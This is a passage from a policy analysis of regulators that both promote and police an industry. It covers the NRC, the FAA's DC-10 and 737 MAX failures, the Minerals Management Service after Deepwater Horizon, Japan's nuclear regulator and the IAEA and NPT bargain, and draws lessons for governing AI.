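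Another 2025 order requires independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit significant rules to the White House for review. They had previously been exempt. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. The president's influence over the agency has therefore grown at the same time as its mission has changed.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing system. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) calls the revision possibly the most consequential in a generation. A broad proposal on licensing and oversight followed in September. On October 22 the agency completed its first major change to reactor regulation under the order. The rule lets companies support a commercial application with test data from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense).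 The NRC says the rule contributes to the "safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

Reformers can reasonably ask why a company should repeat a test that the government has already done. The NRC will still make its own evaluation, and applicants must identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to the agency's announcement in Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Critics can reply that the Department of Energy promotes nuclear power, a job Congress separated from regulation in 1974. If the department's staff choose which tests to run, their priorities will shape the evidence that reaches the regulator, even if the regulator studies it impartially.

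On October 30 the NRC completed a rule on hearings in which opponents contest a licence, which aims to resolve most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, Newsroom America reports. When interest rates are high, a delay of several years can ruin a project, as the $1 billion example shows, and opponents can exploit that by prolonging a weak case. But the emergency cooling hearings, which lasted a year and a half, revealed disagreements among the AEC's own experts that the agency had not volunteered. The new timetable would not necessarily have shortened those hearings, because they concerned a general rule and not one plant's licence, but it would limit the time opponents of a single reactor have to uncover similar disagreements.

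The NRC then narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had doubted Fermi 1. Under a rule the agency announced on November 12, the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its members will no longer review routine applications, so they will have more time for difficult ones. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change.

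A first-of-its-kind breeder like Fermi 1 would still go to the committee. The emergency cooling problem is a harder test of the rule, because it arose in reactors of a familiar type that manufacturers had made much larger. The committee was the first to warn about these larger reactors. It can still review emerging safety issues, but someone has to notice them first, and the members may be less likely to do so if they see fewer ordinary applications.

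The danger of the 18-month limit comes from combining it with pressure to approve. Officials with one question still open in the eighteenth month could grant the licence on condition that the company answers it later, as the AEC did in 1956. The limit alone need not make the NRC lax, because a regulator that runs out of time can refuse an application for lack of evidence, and a firm deadline might encourage companies to submit better applications.

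If safety standards do slip, the new mission statement will be only one possible cause. Within about two and a half years, the NRC has also had to adapt to deadlines, White House review, quicker hearings and a narrower role for its advisers. Accidents are too rare to show the effect of any one of these changes for decades, but the reasons officials give for particular decisions could show it sooner. Vance's comment about delaying an important program is better evidence against the AEC's dual mandate than any comparison of accident rates. The public knows about the doubts he set aside because Murray mentioned them at a budget hearing. Since 1957 the law has required the advisory committee's reports on licence applications to be public, but they will be a less complete record if the committee reviews fewer reactors.

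## The Federal Aviation Administration before and after 1996

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the safety of American civil aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. Congress had broken up an agency to take promotion away from the nuclear regulator, but in 1996 it left the FAA whole and changed only a few words in the law that sets out its aims. The FAA made a notorious mistake under the old wording and another under the new, so its history is a rough test of whether the wording of a mandate matters.

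### The duty to promote flying

American aviation law required the government to promote aviation from the start. The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) made it the duty of the Secretary of Commerce "to foster air commerce", partly by encouraging the building of airports. The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* created the FAA and listed what its Administrator had to treat as in the public interest. The first item was regulating air commerce so as "to best promote its development and safety", and the second was "the promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics". Another section directed the Administrator to foster civil aviation at home and abroad.

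The list put development and safety in the same clause and did not rank them. But Congress left accident investigations to a separate board rather than the FAA, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does that work today. The NTSB does not promote the airline industry and has no rules of its own to defend, and its reports are among the best evidence of the FAA's failures.

### The DC-10's cargo door

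On June 12, 1972, a ground worker in Detroit had trouble closing the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10, a large jet made by McDonnell Douglas. He waited for the electric motor that drove the door's latches to stop, then pulled a handle that was supposed to slide a locking pin behind each latch. The latches had not closed fully, but he forced the handle shut, bending a tube inside the mechanism.

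The cargo door came off at about 11,750 feet. Air rushed out of the hold, and the cabin floor above it collapsed. The cables that controlled the tail and rear engine ran through the floor beams, and several snapped or jammed. The crew still landed in Detroit, and all 67 people on board survived, 11 with minor injuries. In its *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973), the NTSB blamed the badly engaged latches and a design that let the door look closed when it wasn't.

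Three airlines had already reported latch failures to McDonnell Douglas, and on May 30 the company had issued a service bulletin recommending thicker wire for the latch motors. It cited flight delays, not danger, as the reason. Airlines may ignore a service bulletin, which is a manufacturer's advice, but they must obey an airworthiness directive from the FAA. No directive covered the DC-10's cargo doors. The bulletin was only 13 days old, and American had not yet replaced the wire.

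The accident gave the FAA a good reason to make the advice mandatory. The NTSB sent it safety recommendations, and McDonnell Douglas issued another bulletin to stop workers from forcing the handle. But the FAA issued no directive, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*. The company did not mark the new bulletin as an alert, so airlines had little reason to think lives depended on it.

In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Fourmilab's *Tracking with Closeups* (2021), a post on a personal website, attributes the crash directly to the missing directive. The FAA issued a directive dated March 6, within days of the crash. The NTSB (1974) then inspected several of the modified aircraft and found that the locking pins were hard to see through the new inspection window, even with a flashlight. Later that year the FAA (1974) made more of the manufacturer's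 bulletins compulsory, including one on latch motor wiring, which was also the subject of the original May 1972 bulletin.

The FAA had gone almost 21 months without issuing an order that it then produced in days, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for the delay. This looks like dilution, but the delay alone does not establish the motive. Officials may have wanted to protect a new American airliner, or they may have trusted the manufacturer to persuade its own customers. An agency responsible only for safety could have made that second mistake too.

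### What Congress struck out

In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades. Lunken, a former FAA inspector, recalls in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that critics accused the FAA of letting the airline's cost-cutting affect safety, and that Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to reconsider the dual mandate.

Senator Ron Wyden sponsored the amendment. In the Congressional Record (1996), he described an official who believes that better flight data recorders would greatly improve safety but cost a lot. Wyden complained that the dual mandate required that official to decide whether the safety benefits outweighed the cost to the industry.

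Congress passed the change that October, in *104th Congress Public Law 264* (1996), under the heading "Elimination of dual mandate".

| 1958 | After 1996 |
|---|---|
| No ranking of aims | "safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Regulate "to best promote its development and safety" | Regulate "in a way that best promotes safety" |
| "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics" | "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology" |
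| "encourage and foster the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce" | "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce" |

Congress changed less than the heading suggested. It removed "promoting" but kept "encouraging", and it added new technology to the list of things to encourage. The House also wanted to delete the promotional language in the last row, but Congress adopted the Senate's proposal to add a reference to safety instead. The new wording was still in the U.S. Code in July 2026, and the section containing the language in the last row is still titled *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*.

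The negotiators who settled the final text explained in the U.S. Congress's conference report that they did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". They wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict between promotion and safety. The FAA therefore moved from two unranked aims to something like the middle position, with safety first and encouragement of the industry below it, rather than becoming a safety-only agency.

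The amendment also did not resolve Wyden's dilemma. Unless the FAA requires every improvement, however small, an official who puts safety first must still decide whether an expensive recorder is worth having. Congress clearly expected the agency to keep considering costs. In the same law, it told the FAA to choose the cheapest or least burdensome option that would provide comparable safety when writing rules for certain small airports. It also ordered a review of older regulations that cost $25 million or more a year. A House hearing, *Reducing Unfunded Federal Mandates and Regulatory Burdens* (1995), had already explored ways to relieve the aviation industry without endangering passengers. This pressure came from the FAA's overseers and would have existed under any mandate.

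### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on March 8, 2017. It was the twelfth variant of an airliner that the agency had first certified in 1967, but its flight computer had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

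That happened on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta in October 2018. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. After landing, the captain reported some warning messages but not this remedy. The next day, October 29, MCAS pushed the nose of the same plane down more than 20 times. Its new crew lost control 13 minutes after takeoff, and all 189 people on board died.

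The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive but let the MAX keep flying. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. Regulators grounded the MAX only after this second crash, which brought the total death toll to 346.

This time the FAA issued a binding order after the first accident, which it had failed to do in 1972. But the order did not remove the danger, and the FAA again acted decisively only after a second crash.

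Boeing's own employees had carried out part of the certification under Organization Designation Authorization, a program in which the FAA authorises a manufacturer's staff to do some of its work. The program's lead administrator at Boeing was also a Boeing vice president. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examined the resulting conflicts of interest and what it called a history of FAA bias in Boeing's favor. It described the agency's oversight as "grossly insufficient" and blamed regulatory capture. The report is not neutral, since the committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

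Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant airplane could crash twice in less than five months, the rules themselves needed fixing. That inference is a little quick, because a sound system could occasionally approve a bad design. But the FAA had more than four months after the first crash to deal with the fault that caused both.

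### Did the words matter?

The FAA failed when it had a duty to promote aviation, and it failed again with the MAX after Congress had removed that duty. This doesn't show that a regulator's mandate makes no difference, because the FAA still had a duty to encourage aviation and Congress told it to carry on as before. The MAX is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a legislature can fix a regulator by editing its aims, but much weaker evidence against actually separating promotion from regulation, which Congress did not attempt.

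A better explanation is that the promotion of aviation continued by other routes, most clearly through delegation. The 1958 Act already let the Administrator delegate powers to private persons, and the 1996 amendment did not change that provision. A Boeing employee who checks a design for the FAA still depends on Boeing for a salary, and Boeing wants to sell the plane. The competition between visible and invisible work that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe therefore occurs within the manufacturer, where a change to the FAA's statute does not affect anyone's pay or career advancement.

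Money probably mattered too, because a regulator with too few engineers has to rely on the manufacturer's. In 1996 the negotiators noted that the FAA's 90-day review, after that year's accidents, had identified a need for more staff, and they asked a commission to consider the agency's "unmet and underfunded needs". Congress therefore knew in 1996 of a practical weakness that new wording could not fix, though this does not prove that the agency was short of engineers when it certified the MAX two decades later.

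The committee's staff also called for a change of culture at both Boeing and the FAA. Culture is the hardest of these explanations to test, because almost any lenient decision can serve as evidence of a lenient culture. Delegation is easier to test. If it was the main problem, the FAA's worst errors should be concentrated in the work it handed to manufacturers, and its own engineers should have done better on similar systems. If the FAA's engineers did equally badly, something else was the main cause, and taking the work back would not help much.

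### The fall in accidents

Both failures happened while flying was becoming much safer. Even the House committee that attacked the FAA referred to "significant advances in aviation safety over the last two decades". The Gore Commission, a White House panel on aviation safety and security set up in 1996, called for accident rates to fall fivefold within ten years, which would have required a drop of about 15% every year.

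A simple comparison of accident rates before and after the 1996 amendment cannot show that it improved safety, because airliners had been getting safer for decades before Congress changed the law. Suppose that fatal accidents fell from 8 per 10 million flights to 4 in the decade before the change, and from 4 to 2 in the decade after it. The amendment would have contributed nothing, because the rate was already halving every ten years. It would deserve credit only if the rate had fallen faster after the change than before.

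Even then, other provisions of the same law would be strong alternative explanations for any improvement. Congress made airlines check a pilot's record before hiring, let the FAA keep voluntary safety reports confidential to encourage people to make them, and ordered a computer system to help the agency decide where to send inspectors. Each of these provisions changed what somebody had to do, whereas Congress did not intend the amendment about promotion to change anything.

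Airlines and manufacturers also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft, kill customers and frighten others away. Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the MAX disasters led to the grounding of Boeing's best-selling jet and cost the company billions of dollars. Promotion and safety are partly complementary in aviation, because an agency that wants more people to fly also wants them to feel safe. Much of the long improvement in safety might have happened under either version of the FAA's mandate.

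This self-interest has limits. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016, yet in 2011 it placed the largest order Boeing had ever received. Passengers can also punish an unsafe airline only if they know it is unsafe. Wyden complained in 1996 that travellers could find out how often an airline was late or damaged bags, but could hardly find out whether it had been fined for breaking a major safety law. A second provision he wrote required the NTSB to publish accident data in a form the public could use, so part of the market's pressure for safety depended on the government.

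### Promotion in space and control of the skies

The FAA also regulates commercial spaceflight, and it still has a duty to promote that industry, according to the Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict*. Wyden's objection to the dual mandate would apply equally to rockets. Congress may have treated the two industries differently because spaceflight is younger. It told officials to foster aviation in 1926, when that industry was young, and did not reconsider until 1996. It gave the nuclear regulator a promotional duty at a similarly early stage. AI is at that stage now, so lawmakers will probably be tempted to do the same.

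The Reason Foundation, a think tank that has long campaigned to move air traffic control out of the FAA, sees a more serious conflict in the FAA both running air traffic control and regulating its safety. Controllers can fit in more flights by letting aircraft fly closer together, but that can reduce the margin for error. The FAA judges an airline's request to make such a tradeoff from outside, but it is judging its own operations when the request comes from its controllers.

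The think tank's examples suggest that the FAA is gentler with its own staff than with airline pilots. After a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, the agency began a large effort to revise the rules on pilots' fatigue and working hours. It made no such effort for controllers after a crash at Lexington, Kentucky, even though the NTSB had found that a controller's fatigue was a factor. When two Northwest Airlines pilots flew past their destination, also in 2009, the FAA suspended their licences at once. Its controllers took more than an hour to alert the military, instead of the required ten minutes, and there is no record that the agency took any action against them.

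An advocate picked these cases, and they show unequal treatment rather than extra accidents. Better evidence may be available abroad. In 2001, the International Civil Aviation Organization advised governments to separate safety regulation from services such as air traffic control. About 100 countries now get air traffic control from self-funded providers, and separate regulators oversee most of these providers. A study could test whether separation makes flying safer by comparing near-collisions in these countries before and after they separated the two jobs.

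Clinton Oster and John Strong, two academics quoted by the Reason Foundation, claim more modestly that the trade-offs between safety and capacity would be just as difficult after a separation. They expect that two organisations would have to argue about these trade-offs in public, whereas a single organisation can now settle them internally.

### How AI differs from aviation

When a plane crashes, investigators know which aircraft failed and when, and they can often trace the accident to a single part, as they did with the DC-10's door. The FAA can then order every airline to fix that part. Diffuse harm from AI, such as a slight rise in fraud, is much harder to trace.

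Crashes are also frequent enough to track. If airlines make 10 million flights a year and one in a million ends in a crash, about ten will crash each year. If lax regulation doubled the rate, the rise to about 20 would probably be noticeable within a year. By contrast, if developers released 20 advanced AI models a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe would occur only once every 50 years on average, so years without one would be weak evidence of how well the regulator was working.

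Long experience with older versions of a product is a limited guide to the safety of a new one. The 737 had been in use for half a century when the FAA certified the MAX, but the fatal flaw was in software that earlier models did not have. Experience with older AI models may help even less, because developers change far more than one feature between models.

In both cases, the FAA could also ground or repair the remaining aircraft after the first accident. An AI catastrophe might do too much damage for a regulator to learn this way. Smaller incidents could serve as warnings, as the Detroit accident should have done. The break-in at Hugging Face was such a warning, because people could trace it to OpenAI. But a warning prevents the next accident only if someone with authority turns it into a binding order, which the FAA failed to do in 1972.

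Finally, crashes are expensive for the companies that cause them. An airline's victims are mostly its own customers, whereas an AI disaster would largely harm people who aren't the developer's customers. Lawsuits could make the developer pay for some of the harm, but no company could cover the damages from a large enough catastrophe. An AI developer would therefore have less incentive than an airline to stay safe under a lenient regulator, so a promotional duty that did little harm at the FAA could do more at an agency in charge of AI.

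## Other agencies with two mandates, and what comparisons show

The Atomic Energy Commission and the FAA became standard examples of the dual mandate partly because they failed. Few people study an agency that promoted and regulated an industry for decades without a disaster, so the best-known cases tend to make dual mandates look more dangerous than they are. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) observes that researchers looking for lessons for AI have mostly chosen case studies by intuition. The paper instead scores US agencies on five measures, including how many restrictions each imposes and how often its rules mention risk assessment. The FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both scored in the top 5%, so they are reasonable comparisons for an AI regulator. But none of the five measures concerns an agency's mandate or how well it did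 its job.

Regulators with a second job are also very common. In a Harvard dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) identified 49 regulators among 144 US federal agencies. Of these 49, 38 also did other work, such as making grants, lending money or funding research. If disasters struck three of the 49 at random, all three would have a second job about 46% of the time. A run of failures at such agencies is therefore weak evidence that the second job caused them.

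### Three reorganisations after disasters

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from the leases, and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The national commission on the spill found many shortcomings in how the agency regulated, and one of the commission's co-chairmen called MMS "certainly outgunned and possibly captured". The department's inspector general reported that staff at a Louisiana district office had accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from offshore companies.

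Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced on May 19, 2010, a month after the explosion, that he would break up MMS because its missions conflicted. By October 2011 leasing, safety and revenue collection each had a separate office within Interior. But reorganising the agency would not change the inspectors' backgrounds, which one employee had given the inspector general as an explanation for their closeness to the industry. Almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and they had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

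Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, critics argued that the agency's position in the ministry had made it reluctant to supervise the industry properly. Prime Minister Naoto Kan called for separating the agency from the ministry. In August the minister in charge of the crisis announced a plan to merge the agency with an advisory safety commission and put the new body under the Environment Ministry.

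The financial crisis that began in 2007 raised a similar question about the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, which supervises banks and sets interest rates. Critics suspected that it played down problems at banks to protect its reputation for managing the economy. One congressman cited the official examiner's report on the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, which showed that neither the Federal Reserve Bank of New York nor the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped the bank from hiding its debts. The commission does not set interest rates, so a conflict with that job cannot explain its failure. In 2010 Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chairman to oversee that work, and gave consumer protection to a new bureau.

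### A comparison of 144 agencies

To find out whether these failures were typical, Carrigan analyzed scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used to grade almost every federal program between 2002 and 2008. Part of each grade measured whether a program had met its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. Carrigan averaged these scores for each agency, giving more weight to larger programs. He also used staff surveys from 2006 and 2008 to see how many employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

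| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 9 points lower than the other agencies as a group. After Carrigan adjusted for funding and political leaning, the gap was 9.5 points, with a standard error of 3.6, so the true gap could plausibly be between about 2 and 17 points. His estimate was also 9.5 points when he compared agencies within the same government department.

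This supports the case for separate agencies, but it doesn't fit the usual explanation that officials neglect safety because promotion is easier to notice. If that were the reason, mixed agencies should do well at promotion and badly at regulation. They did both about equally badly, averaging 49.0 for their regulatory programs and 48.2 for their other programs. Compared with specialised agencies, they scored 14 points lower on regulatory programs and 8 points lower on other programs. But with only 11 specialised regulators in the sample, chance could easily account for the difference between those gaps.

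Confusion about goals explains only part of the gap. When Carrigan accounted for how well employees understood the connection between their work and the agency's goals, the gap shrank by 14%.

The study has several weaknesses as a test of dual mandates. Most importantly, it covers regulators that also run any other kind of program, not just those that promote the industry they regulate. It also measures whether agencies met their stated goals, not whether they prevented accidents, so an agency with easy goals could score well while the public remained at risk.

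The scores may also be biased, because they came from George W. Bush's budget office, which rated conservative agencies more highly. An agency as conservative as the Department of the Interior had an expected score about 11 points higher than one as liberal as the Department of Labor, a difference slightly larger than the effect of having a single job. Carrigan adjusted for political leaning, but his measure often covered whole departments rather than individual agencies.

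The most serious difficulty is that Congress did not assign jobs to agencies at random. It may combine tasks when they are closely connected and hard to carry out. Such agencies would score poorly even if combining the tasks did no harm, and splitting them could lower their performance further. A better test would follow agencies before and after a split and compare them with similar agencies that stayed whole. Carrigan could not do this with his data because the budget office did not regrade every program each year.

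A later study by Carrigan is more relevant to promoting and regulating AI. It found that federal agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or organisations. An agency with a dual mandate is in this position, since it must help the companies it also restrains.

### Did conflicting mandates cause the oil spill?

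Carrigan found that mixed agencies perform worse, but he doubts that MMS's mandates were the main reason it regulated weakly. He kept both points when he turned the dissertation into a 2017 book with the same title.

Of MMS's two other jobs, collecting revenue is easier to rule out as a cause. The revenue staff worked in a separate division in a different part of the country, had different skills, and shared few computer links with the offshore staff. Congress and its auditors also criticised revenue collection repeatedly, while they rarely complained about offshore regulation before the spill. If MMS had sacrificed safety for revenue, its revenue collection should have gone well.

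Critics also objected that MMS could use some of the oil companies' payments to fund itself. Carrigan points out that these payments were rent on leases not yet producing oil. Approving a well would eventually end the rent, so the arrangement gave MMS a slight reason to be strict. Congress also fixed in advance how much of the rent the agency could keep, so officials had little to gain from individual decisions.

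Leasing is harder to rule out, because the staff who leased tracts worked closely with those who regulated drilling. Some MMS scientists complained that managers gave too little weight to environmental risks when deciding which tracts to lease. Carrigan accepts that the two jobs could conflict, but argues that politicians and the public decided which came first. From the mid-1990s Congress and successive presidents pushed for more offshore drilling. A 2006 law directed MMS to offer 5.8 million acres in the Gulf that had been off limits. The Clinton administration also gave the agency awards for new ways of regulating, including closer cooperation with companies. Shortly before the spill, President Obama remarked that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills". Spills had been at historically low levels, but that was weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

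Carrigan concludes that a regulator with no leasing duties might have behaved much the same under this pressure. That is plausible, but a dual mandate makes such pressure easier to apply, as the FCA's growth objective does in Britain. A president who wanted more drilling could lawfully tell MMS to lease more tracts. Carrigan accepts that separating the duties would help if it shielded officials from political pressure. His evidence against blaming revenue collection is therefore much stronger than his evidence against blaming leasing.

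### What a split costs

The Interior Department created MMS in 1982 to fix an earlier division of responsibilities. Until then, the Bureau of Land Management had leased offshore tracts while the US Geological Survey supervised drilling and collected royalties. The two agencies duplicated some tasks and overlooked others, and oil companies could remove oil without reporting it. The Geological Survey also neglected royalties because it was more interested in science. Interior put leasing and drilling regulation together so that staff could coordinate, and gave revenue collection its own division so that nobody would neglect it.

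When Interior separated leasing from safety again, it faced the old problem of coordinating them. Its 2010 plan acknowledged that the two new bureaus would need "close program coordination". Officials who choose which tracts to lease need to know how dangerous drilling there would be, and safety officials need the same geological information. Carrigan's formal model suggests that coordination becomes more important in the same cases where conflicting goals cause the most confusion, so the agencies that seem most in need of a split may also lose the most from one.

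A split can also divide expertise. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, argued in 2010 that supervising banks gave the central bank knowledge it needed for its other work, such as deciding when to lend to a bank in trouble. They had an interest in defending their institution, but AI agencies could face a similar problem. Staff who promote the use of AI in medicine and staff who test its dangers both need to understand how the models work. If a government can recruit only a few people with that knowledge, a split may leave neither agency with enough.

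Separating two jobs does not settle the conflict between them, either. After the breakup of MMS, both bureaus still answered to the Secretary of the Interior, so the conflict moved up to the Secretary. Japan's plan would have moved it higher still, to the cabinet, because the economy and environment ministries have different ministers. Ministers have less time to study such disputes and more political reasons to prefer one side.

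Salazar had divided the agency by his own order rather than through a new law, which made the change easier to reverse. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Interior merged the two offshore bureaus in July 2026. Democrats and environmentalists objected that this undid a key reform made after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that senior lawmakers had asked for an investigation because they feared weaker oversight. By contrast, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission by law in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is still a separate agency.

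It is too early to know whether the merger has made drilling more dangerous, and other changes will make its effect hard to isolate. In August 2026 Interior proposed easing the safety requirements for drilling in the Arctic (Anchondo 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). This was the Trump administration's second attempt, and the first came while the bureaus were separate, so the merger cannot be the original reason for the policy. Later that month, the head of offshore leasing, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for the oilfield services company Halliburton (Patteson 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Officials can move to the industry whether or not the bureaus are separate, so a split does not remove this route to capture.

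Reorganising also costs money and disrupts work, which is especially awkward just after a disaster. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), Carrigan recommends resisting the urge to reorganise at such times.

### Giving another agency a veto

A government can also protect a neglected goal without splitting the agency. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to government agencies. Biber expects an agency to neglect hard-to-measure goals that conflict with easier-to-measure ones, even if no company has captured it and its officials share Congress's aims. The agency could reduce the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal, but its habits and its staff's professional training often discourage this.

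The US Forest Service manages public forests for wildlife and recreation as well as timber. Congress wrote these aims into law in 1960, but the agency had long concentrated on timber and was slow to collect information about the other uses. Biber acknowledges that Congress kept asking for more timber, so the agency may partly have been doing what Congress wanted.

Biber compares five remedies:

| Remedy | American example | Main drawback |
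|---|---|---|
| The legislature decides for itself | Only Congress can create protected wilderness areas | Legislators have little time |
| Split the agency | Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission | Somebody must still coordinate the work |
| Make the agency study the neglected goal | Agencies must assess the environmental effects of major projects | Agencies often change details but not their overall plans |
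| Let another agency advise it | Wildlife agencies comment on licences for dams | The first agency can ignore the advice |
| Let another agency block its decisions | Wildlife officials review projects that threaten endangered species | Disputes and lawsuits cause delays |

Some statistical evidence suggests that outside advice works. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams, used to put quick approval ahead of environmental protection. In 1986 Congress required it to take comments from wildlife agencies more seriously. J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, whose study Biber describes, found that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and that this was associated with greater participation by wildlife agencies. But their model left out lawsuits, which could also have made the commission more careful.

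Biber considers a veto more effective, particularly when citizens can go to court to enforce it. Under the Endangered Species Act, wildlife officials assess whether another agency's project could wipe out a species, and citizens can sue if the officials are too lenient. Lawsuits over the spotted owl helped change the Forest Service in a way that the 1960 law had not. Timber production in national forests fell sharply from the late 1980s, and the agency spent more on wildlife research.

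The Endangered Species Act works like a minimum safety standard that a separate agency applies and citizens can enforce. A government could copy this for AI by letting one department promote the technology while another agency checked each model against the standard. If the safety agency gave in to political pressure, citizens could challenge it in court.

Such vetoes can also block useful projects. When the Port of Oakland in California wanted to expand, it needed permission from several agencies, each with its own narrow goal and the power to stop the work. After several years of reviews and lawsuits, the agencies still had not settled whether or how the port could dredge San Francisco Bay. An AI developer could face a similar deadlock if separate agencies for privacy, employment, security and safety could each stop a release. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by giving only one agency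 a veto and limiting that veto to the gravest risks.

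## Whether benefit provisions win agreement, and at what price

International limits need the consent of the countries they bind, whereas a legislature can give one of its agencies a veto over another without either agency's consent. Diplomats offered benefits in nuclear agreements to win that consent from countries long before they did so for AI.

### An agency that promotes and inspects

In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to help countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes. The speech did not mention safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks that show whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Inspectors for Peace* (Davenport, 2022), a review of Elisabeth Röhrlich's history of the agency, recounts how negotiators added them. Eisenhower wanted the United States and the Soviet Union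 to donate nuclear material to a common stock, which would also have left the Soviets with less for bombs. Negotiators abandoned the stock, but they worried that countries might divert shared materials to weapons, so they gave the new agency the job of checking for diversion.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. The first objective in its statute is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The second is to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. Safeguards covered projects that the agency helped or supervised, and anything else that a state asked it to inspect. A country that built a reactor without the agency's help could therefore refuse inspection.

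Inspection also started slowly. The IAEA hired its first inspector two years after it opened and carried out its first inspection in 1962. Developing countries suspected that the great powers wanted inspections in order to keep nuclear technology to themselves. According to Davenport, Röhrlich's history shows that the agency needed both roles to win and keep international support, because states accepted control in exchange for access.

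That is a historian's judgment about what would have happened otherwise, and there was no inspection-only agency to compare with the IAEA. But it fits a wider pattern that Röhrlich describes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, in which governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. Röhrlich adds that Eisenhower had other reasons to stress benefits. His proposal helped to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and drew public attention away from its military uses.

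### The treaty bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, greatly extended the IAEA's inspections. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, including those they had developed without outside help. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires other countries to help develop it if they can. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

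UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* ranks peaceful use and non-proliferation in two different ways. The right to peaceful use applies only "in conformity with Articles I and II", which ban the spread of nuclear weapons, so no state can justify a bomb by citing the value of nuclear power. But Article III requires inspectors to "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties". A state can use that clause to argue against an intrusive inspection, which makes it harder to check whether the state is keeping to the ban.

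Under Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons were also to share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a charge that excluded the cost of research. Engineers had hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbors, but the idea soon lost its appeal. India, which never joined the treaty, called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion. Negotiators who write benefits into an agreement while a technology is young may commit themselves to spreading its most dangerous form.

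### Did the benefits win over anyone?

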